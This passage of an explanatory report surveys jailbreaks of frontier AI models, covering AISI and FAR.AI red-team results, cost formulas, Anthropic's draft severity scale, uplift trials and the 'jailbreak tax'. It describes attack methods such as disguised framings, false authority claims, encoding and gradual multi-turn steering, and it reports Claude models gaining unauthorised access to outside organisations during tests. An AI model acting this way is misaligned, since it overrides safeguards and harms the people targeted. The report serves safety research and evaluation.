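The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested safeguards at several companies, but it reports the results without saying which company each belongs to. In December 2025, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government (2025) describes as an overview of two years of testing. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

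An AISI expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system for biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking another leading system, released six months later, required a new method and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. This comparison covers only two models and one field, so it shows how much good safeguards can add but not how fast the whole industry is improving.

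In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, also reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Davies calls time a rough metric, and it depends heavily on which methods the attacker already knows.

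AISI attributes the gap in protection between subjects partly to classifiers that cover only one kind of misuse. It also thinks a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the developer can block more of it without annoying customers. A model can therefore look very robust in a system card about biology while people on social media get it to produce other harmful content within minutes.

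More capable models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). Greater capability can even help an attacker, for example if the model can decode messages that a weaker monitoring model can't. AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into safeguards. If so, a developer can match its competitors in capability and still have much weaker safeguards.

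In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI later found a universal cyber jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

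AISI's testers had less success with Fable 5. After about two days, they couldn't reliably get it to complete long cyber tasks. The finding that every system had a universal jailbreak is a year old, so it doesn't show that AISI could break today's strongest safeguards as quickly. But Davies expects attackers to keep improving too, and thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

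### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of a jailbreak

AISI's red team hadn't published a newer comparison across developers by late November 2026. The most detailed recent one comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that launched a public leaderboard in July. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, explain how they tested models from four companies:

1. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are framings that can carry a harmful request. The rest add something to the request, such as a false claim of authority, disguise it, or follow up on the model's first answer.
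2. They wrote software to combine the techniques. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so they drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500.
3. They assembled 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specific technical details, and half make the harmful purpose obvious.
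4. They sent the attacks to each model through its API. Three automated graders checked whether an answer complied, addressed the request and included enough of the harmful details on a checklist.
5. They tried each combination on 8 requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it succeeded on half of those, on all 72.
6. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of all the requests in one domain.

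The graders probably undercounted jailbreaks. FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful attempts and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successful.

FAR.AI calculates the cost in two ways. Its headline figure is a simple average, the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The second method estimates what an attacker who needs only one would spend. This attacker tries combinations in random order, screens each on a few requests, and pays for a full test only if it does well. The expected cost is

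$$C = \bar{c}\,\big[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\big] \cdot \frac{N}{\sum_v w_v} \cdot R$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt, $K_1 = 8$ is the number of requests in the screen, $\bar{s}$ is the average chance of passing it, and $K = 103$ is the number of requests needed to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. The fraction estimates how many combinations the attacker has to try. $N$ is the number of combinations tested, and $w_v$ is the chance that combination $v$ passes both the screen and the full test. The factor $R$ is at least 1 and raises the cost if the successful combinations are near copies of one another, since they then represent fewer separate weaknesses.

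If no combination works, the sum in the formula is close to zero and the cost becomes infinite, so FAR.AI replaces the sum with about 3, a standard statistical correction. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The correction therefore gives a minimum cost instead of an estimate.

### Two well-defended models and two weak ones

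The table lists the results for each company's latest flagship model at the time of the test.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one | Modelled cost, cyber | Modelled cost, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
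| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $581 | Above $14,200 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $206 | Above $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and nearly half did on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly exploited the same weak domains random search had found, but far more efficiently. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

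The minimum of $14,200 is the same wherever random search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, because it reflects how much FAR.AI tested. It therefore doesn't mean that the well-defended models are equally robust. A larger test that also found nothing would give a higher minimum.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, overstated one result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked in one domain, and random search found none that worked on Grok 4.5 in biology. The post also gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, far below the $206 in the table. The $24 figure is the simple average, which is less relevant to an attacker who needs only one reliable jailbreak.

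Biology was the exception for both weak models. The expert had found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 but found none for Grok 4.5. Safeguards in the other four domains stayed about as weak or got weaker. xAI, Grok's developer, can evidently strengthen safeguards when it focuses on a subject.

In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to mature. He also says the boundary between dangerous and harmless knowledge is clearer in biology than in chemistry. International treaties already list chemical weapons, but the sensitive knowledge about manufacturing them has many ordinary uses.

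Developers also differ in how they prioritize fixing jailbreaks. Gleave said that one developer had said fixing a serious universal jailbreak was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as its highest priority.

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires a model's safeguards to stop any known or easily discovered combination of these techniques from reliably producing usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other developers already use, such as filters, monitors that read a model's reasoning, and classifiers that read its activations, so a model that fails is behind the state of the art. A model that passes may still have serious weaknesses.

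### What the dollar figure leaves out

The cost covers API use by someone who already has FAR.AI's software. It excludes the expert's time, the work of building the software and the risk of a ban, and it isn't a market price for a jailbreak. It is most useful for ranking models, and the ranking stayed the same when FAR.AI varied its assumptions.

More importantly, the test excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. Someone with a better method might therefore break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for much less than $14,000.

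Two tests of GPT-5.5 suggest how large the difference can be. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and their time would have cost $1,200 at an assumed rate of $200 an hour. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its later test, but OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards by then, so part of the difference may be real improvement. Still, FAR.AI's result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would hold against a skilled attacker who can learn from each failure.

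FAR.AI scored written answers and didn't test how well the models carry out tasks as agents, an omission that matters particularly in cybersecurity. It also didn't check directly whether the answers were accurate or gave an attacker new abilities. So the leaderboard shows that Grok 4.5 is easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, but not that a jailbroken Grok 4.5 is as dangerous as a jailbroken Fable 5.

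### Later models and Cisco's biology test

Grok's position may have improved since July. F5 (2026), a company that sells security products, ranks models by their resistance to common attacks. In August, Fable 5 entered its ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI. A later version of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third with a score of 93.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh with 92.3. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, is tenth with 89.2.

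If the change is real, it supports FAR.AI's view that known defences can fix most of the weaknesses it found. But F5's index covers common jailbreaks in general and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, so a good score doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would resist FAR.AI's attacks in chemistry or cybersecurity.

A test by the technology company Cisco seems to contradict FAR.AI's good results in biology. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the restrictions. Their success rates reached 88%.

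Both results can be right. Cisco steered its conversations gradually, while FAR.AI fixed its follow-up messages in advance. "Information about biological weapons" can also include material much less useful than the detailed answers FAR.AI required. The product names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each cover several models with different safeguards. Cisco's result is a good reason to distrust claims that any chatbot is safe on biology, but it isn't evidence of a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

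### DeepSeek and models with open weights

FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. It has tested them separately. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one, but estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a prominent example because it publishes the weights of highly capable models. Fortune (2025) reports that in early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on its R1 model, and all 50 worked.

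DeepSeek's safeguards were still weak more than a year later. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three kinds of attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

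DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, which shows why developers shouldn't treat such refusals as evidence of robustness to jailbreaks. When tested only on undisguised requests, a model that anyone can jailbreak in 15 minutes can look as safe as one that takes an expert weeks to jailbreak.

The researchers used DeepSeek's official API, so DeepSeek could have blocked these attacks with filters on its servers, but those filters wouldn't have affected people running the model from downloaded weights. For some security work, attackers may not need a jailbreak. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that an August version of the model refused none of 840 tasks involving real software flaws and cost half as much per success as the highest-scoring model in the test, which included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Fireworks offers DeepSeek's model to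 its customers, so it has an interest in a good result.

### Can attackers simply use another model?

FAR.AI argues that public safety depends largely on the weakest capable models an attacker can use. If Fable 5 refuses to help a terrorist, they can try Grok and then DeepSeek. On this view, strengthening one company's API safeguards achieves little while other companies' safeguards stay weak.

The argument can be stated as a minimum. Let $A(t)$ be the set of available models that can do a harmful task $t$. For each model $m$, let $j_m$ be the cost of getting past its safeguards and $u_m(t)$ the cost of then completing the task. An attacker who knows all the options pays

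$$C(t) = \min_{m \in A(t)} \big(j_m + u_m(t)\big)$$

Suppose Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 can answer a set of chemistry questions equally well. FAR.AI's modelled cost of a chemistry jailbreak is $102 for Grok 4.5 and at least $14,200 for Fable 5. Even if Anthropic made Fable 5 a hundred times harder to jailbreak, an attacker could still get the answers from Grok 4.5 for $102.

FAR.AI's own researchers chose their models this way. They used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their test, and open-weight models to rate the requests because proprietary models often refused. Criminals will presumably also switch models when one refuses.

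FAR.AI acknowledges that an attacker who tries several models may give up or attract attention before finding a weak one. Strong safeguards on popular products can therefore stop some careless or impulsive people even when weaker models are available. This benefit is probably small against organised groups, since some of the techniques that worked in FAR.AI's test take about 15 minutes to find online.

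The main reply is that an attacker can only switch to a model that can do the task. If only Fable 5 can do it, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are not in $A(t)$, and the attacker has to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. Poorly safeguarded models elsewhere therefore undermine the case for guarding old capabilities, but not new ones.

This reply has limits because whether a model is "able to do the job" depends on the user. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more scaffolding (the software and instructions that guide a model through a task). In the formula, such a model has a low $j_m$ but a high $u_m(t)$. Skilled attackers can switch to it early, but unskilled ones still need the stronger model.

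The argument is also a poor excuse for neglecting safeguards, because every developer could point to a weaker rival and none would have a reason to improve first. Companies that sell access through an API could close much of the gap in protection by adopting known defences. Developers of open-weight models have to act before release. Gleave favours filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which OpenAI did for its open gpt-oss models. Gleave also expects that if all US developers adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open models, most of which come from China.

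### How long a lead lasts

How much protection a well-guarded API provides depends on how soon a poorly guarded model catches up. AISI estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The four-month figure comes from a set of general benchmarks, and the eight-month figure from tests of how long a task a model can complete. AISI suggested that open models might struggle more with long tasks. Serious cyberattacks are long tasks, so the eight-month figure seems more relevant to them.

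The lead over other companies' closed models can be much shorter. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. By mid-May, AISI had found that GPT-5.5, which was generally available, was comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws. People outside Anthropic's programme then had access to similar abilities, subject to safeguards that AISI's experts had broken in six hours. Gleave estimates that other developers are three to six months behind the leaders, while Anthropic forecast a gap of six to twelve months for Mythos-class models.

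Current models are ahead of those released earlier in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into the AISI test network that GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, reliably broke into. An attacker limited to models at Sol's level couldn't have matched Astra's result in that test. If open models still trail by four to eight months, one with abilities similar to Astra's would appear between January and May 2027. This estimate extrapolates from general benchmarks, and the gap may have changed. F5 reported in August that it was still narrowing.

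Open models may already have caught up with the leading models on some kinds of help with biology. By late 2025, every leading model that AISI tested was better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. If open models trail by eight months, they would have reached that level by August 2026. Safeguards on the newest models would then mainly restrict access to more advanced abilities, such as helping to design something new.

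A new capability currently takes probably about four to eight months to reach poorly guarded open models, and anywhere from a few weeks to six months to reach other companies' APIs. Safeguards provide their full benefit only if developers keep them working for that whole period by fixing jailbreaks as they appear.

AISI calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the new capability before attackers can get it cheaply. Its value depends on what defenders can finish in that time. A software company can fix many flaws in eight months, but Gleave points out that some hospitals take more than a year to install patches. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that would make people resistant to a new virus.

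## How much a successful jailbreak gives an attacker

A jailbreak gives an attacker no new ability if another model would have given the same help. The number of jailbreaks found doesn't reflect this, because it counts a method that produces a textbook exercise the same as one that produces a working attack. The number can even rise as a model gets safer. When a developer widens its safety margin, the classifier blocks more harmless requests, and getting any of them answered then counts as a jailbreak.

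### The draft severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates each jailbreak by the danger it creates. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find its level.

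| Axis | What the assessor judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes an attacker beyond tools they already have | Existing tools do as well | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the method works on | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
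| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill it takes to turn a known method into a running attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

Capability gain is about skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill at using language models. A jailbreak that needs an expert prompter but yields an exploit that would take a top hacker weeks to write scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Capability gain is lower if a method produces ten supposed exploits and only an expert can tell which one works, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

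A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or public it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if they think the total understates the danger but can't lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising the level include a critical new flaw in widely used software, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

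Adding the scores looks odd at first, since breadth is no substitute for real help. It makes more sense if each point multiplies the danger by some factor $k$, which would fit Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". With scores $g$, $b$, $e$ and $d$ on the four axes, the danger would then be proportional to

$$k^{\,g+b+e+d} = k^g \cdot k^b \cdot k^e \cdot k^d$$

On this reading, a jailbreak that scores zero for breadth can still be dangerous because it leaves one target to attack. But if the capability gain is zero, there is no danger. Adding up points can't express this, so the scale needs a separate rule.

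*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from ordinary tutorials.

### The Log4Shell example

In its main worked example, Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks an AI model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool built into a great deal of software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool or model could find it then, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak, with the same output, provides zero capability gain and is CJS-0.

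This assessment is right for the output, which an attacker can get from a free scanner, but it may be wrong for the jailbreak method. As with the technique in the Amazon report, a jailbreak that works on known flaws might also work on unknown ones, and under the zero-gain rule evaluators would stop scoring before checking whether it does.

### Who sets the baseline

Anthropic's draft counts scanners, public collections of exploits and comparable publicly deployed resources as things an attacker already has. The assessor has to decide which resources belong on that list. This baseline also changes over time, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges when discussing capability thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The forum expects some of today's advanced capabilities to become commonplace in defensive work.

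So each release of a stronger model can lower the severity of the next jailbreak, including jailbreaks of other companies' models. This is often justified, because attackers have more options than before. But it can produce absurd results. Suppose two companies sell models that can write a certain kind of exploit but refuse to. If someone jailbreaks the first model and the assessor treats the second as available to attackers, the assessed capability gain is zero. The second company can use the same reasoning when someone jailbreaks its model, so both jailbreaks are rated CJS-0, even though the public couldn't get the exploit from either model before.

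An assessor can avoid this circular reasoning by comparing the jailbroken model with what other models do for an ordinary user with their safeguards on. If there is a known way around those safeguards, the comparison should account for the time and skill it takes. The baseline can fairly include what a rival model does once jailbroken if anyone can jailbreak it in 15 minutes, but not if doing so takes experts weeks.

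A moving baseline can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Each new jailbreak might get a low rating because it gives attackers only slightly more than they had a month earlier, even though the total increase over two years is large. This is acceptable in a scale meant for deciding how urgently to respond to one jailbreak, but it means that a long run of low ratings is poor evidence that the overall risk is low.

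The baseline also depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic scores capability gain highest when experts would find the help useful. In cybersecurity, though, a jailbreak that turned thousands of unskilled people into competent intruders could do more harm than one that saved a few experts some time. Mitchell's account suggests that the scale allows for this, since a method can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack needs.

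### Can developers grade their own failures?

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave doubt that developers can rate the severity of jailbreaks impartially. They argue that developers have a reason to understate it, because companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. They support the CJS scale and want other companies to help develop it, but they also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

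Their own experience supports some of this. Gleave reports that AI companies dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings and don't guarantee that they will act on them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Both accounts come from people whose findings the companies had disputed or ignored, and FAR.AI could gain work from a system with more outside testing. But the conflict of interest they describe is real, and the rule against lowering a total doesn't remove it, because a lenient assessor can still give lower scores on the axes.

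In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks, warn every affected company and publish how long repairs take. They would model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS shortly before the CJS draft, would instead make the US government responsible for rating jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies and rate it. A developer wouldn't choose the comparison models for its own case. But officials have their own interests, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed, so published criteria would matter as much as who applies them.

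Security professionals also have two decades of experience with a similar scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) warns that organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw. The US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS scores. Its author wants the jailbreak scale to account for the systems and data the model can reach, and would like a neutral body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit, to own it. The author helped found OWASP's competing scale.

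By late November 2026, Anthropic was still calling the CJS scale an early draft. It covers only cybersecurity, and there is no equivalent scale for jailbreaks that give help with biology.

### What unguarded models add in the laboratory

Capability gain is the most important axis, because if it is zero the others don't matter. It is also the hardest to measure. In biology, the most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by the research nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without protocols or technical training.

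The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, which gave them roughly the access a good jailbreak would provide.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
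| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the participants with AI models got further through most of the tasks and completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

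According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, many experts had predicted a larger effect than the trial found. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for models from mid-2025, but it couldn't rule out a doubling because only nine people finished the core tasks.

Some people took the result as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from hands-on work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed participants' chats and notebooks for one task, choosing pieces of DNA and joining them together. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. But many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last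 attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

The models had often given bad advice at this step, which participants could have completed on a computer. If better advice had led all 77 people to start laboratory work with the right plan, and 41% had then succeeded, about 32 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better, so a repeat of the trial could well show a larger effect.

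SecureBio's scientists also think people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this, since more than half the novices without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the whole core sequence, so completing it is a considerable barrier even if each skill is basic.

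Repeating such trials for each new generation of models is slow. A member of the evaluation group METR (2026) says the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. A large AI company can afford that, but newer models had replaced the ones tested by the time the results came out.

### What models add on a computer

AI help made a much larger difference when novices only had to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. They worked for up to 13 hours on the longest set. With access to several AI models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

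The multiplier makes the novices sound more capable than they were. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, gives their accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so they got most answers wrong even with AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that users with more practice could have gained more.

The models in this study had their safeguards on, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. Some participants had experience testing language models, and the developers may not have wanted to block any of the information. Still, the result illustrates that much useful help requires no jailbreak.

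Both trials compared people who had AI models with people who had none, so neither measured the gain from a jailbreak directly. A real attacker can already use a model with its safeguards on, and a jailbreak adds only what the safeguards would have blocked. If $S_0$, $S_g$ and $S_u$ are the success rates with no model, a guarded model and an unguarded model, the trial at Active Site estimated $S_u/S_0$, while the gain from a jailbreak is $S_u/S_g$. A guarded model probably helps somewhat with the permitted parts of the work, so the gain from a jailbreak would be smaller than the trial's estimate. A trial with a third group, using guarded models, could measure that gain.

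### Gains in cyberattacks

Attackers need less skill of their own to use an unguarded model for a cyberattack, because the model can work directly with code and networks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* gives this as one reason why cyber threats are arriving sooner than threats in other fields. Capability gains are also easier to measure for the same reason, since testers can run two models on the same target and compare the results.

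The AI Security Institute's test of 1 December comes close to doing this. With safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra reliably broke into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into. An attacker who could already use Sol without restrictions would therefore gain a great deal from a jailbreak that removed all of Astra's cyber safeguards. That would justify a high score for capability gain on the CJS scale. The test had no human participants, though, so it doesn't show how much a particular criminal would gain.

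Models' hacking skills carry over from simulated networks to at least some real ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Nobody had asked the models to attack them. The report doesn't show how well defended the three organisations were.

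Real attackers also use these skills. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign, reported by Anthropic in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation on its own. By September 2026, criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns. Attackers evidently find the models worth using, but these cases have no control group, so nobody can tell how many of the intrusions would have happened without AI.

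### Whether a jailbroken model gives worse answers

Even a jailbreak that gets past every safeguard may give the attacker less than the model's full capabilities, because disguising a request from the classifier can also make the model's answer worse. Older tests often missed this because they counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a benchmark that also scores how useful the answer is.

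In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken, without grading weapons advice. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. The loss, which they called the jailbreak tax, reached 92% for the worst of eight jailbreaks. If this had held for later models, developers could have argued that the jailbreaks people find are mostly useless.

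It mostly hasn't held. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers. The researchers measured the tax as

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

where $A_0$ is the model's accuracy without a jailbreak and $A_J$ its accuracy with one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the test, lost only 7.7% when it was allowed to reason at length. Many of the jailbreaks disguised the request in a code, and stronger models are better at decoding it.

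The most effective attack, the AI Security Institute's automated Boundary Point Jailbreaking technique, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. On three models with Anthropic's classifiers, it also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest classifier then in use. That is a serious result, although the test used only one small set of prompts.

Zhu and colleagues probably slightly understate how much jailbreaks reduce a model's abilities. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the one with the best score, which they could do because they had the answers. An attacker would have to find the best one by practising on harmless questions. Still, the researchers, who work at Anthropic, concluded that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model much less capable. Their finding also weakens one of OpenAI's checks on GPT-6 Astra,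 which discounted jailbreaks that greatly reduced the model's abilities. The check is still valid, but it is likely to rule out fewer jailbreaks as models improve.

The tax was higher on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 acted as an agent, the tax averaged 40%. Small losses can add up over a long task. If a jailbreak made each of ten essential steps 7.7% less likely to succeed, the whole task would be $0.923^{10} \approx 45\%$ as likely to succeed as without the jailbreak. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would lose less.

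### Whether a long task needs a universal jailbreak

Breadth has its own axis on the CJS scale partly because serious attacks have many steps, and a method that works on more kinds of request is more likely to cover them all. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic worries most about jailbreaks that extract accurate, detailed answers to the majority of questions in a field. But an attacker doesn't need help with every step. If $T$ is the set of steps in an attack and $A$ the steps the attacker can manage without a jailbreak, the jailbreak has to unlock only the rest:

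$$T \setminus A \subseteq J$$

where $J$ is again the set of tasks that the jailbreak unlocks.

For a novice, $A$ is small, so $J$ has to be broad. An expert who is stuck on one step may need only a narrow jailbreak. Attackers can also enlarge $A$ by splitting the work into requests that the safeguards permit and using weaker models for some of the rest, as Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5.1. A universal jailbreak is therefore a good measure of what unskilled attackers need, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that a model is safe from skilled attackers.

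A jailbreak can also be broad without lasting through a long task. CNAS proposed a separate axis, depth, for whether the method works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task in which the model acts on its own. The CJS scale has no such axis, so a method that got single answers on many cyber topics could score high for breadth even if the safeguards stopped it whenever the model began a real attack. Adding depth can take much longer than getting the first answer. CNAS notes that the AI Security Institute's testers jailbroke Fable 5 for single answers within hours, then extended the method to longer agentic work within days. Even then, it didn't work reliably on long tasks.

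An attacker's gain also depends on how reliably the jailbreak works. Suppose an attack has 20 blocked steps and a jailbreak works on 75% of tries. With one try per step, the attacker would complete all 20 only 0.3% of the time ($0.75^{20}$). With up to five tries per step, the chance rises to 98%, but the attacker would get about seven refusals along the way, and each one gives the developer a chance to notice. Retrying doesn't help if the jailbreak instead always works on three quarters of requests and never on the others, because about five steps would stay blocked. FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak is a 75% success rate across requests, which could describe either case.

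## Whether misuse can be caught after a jailbreak works

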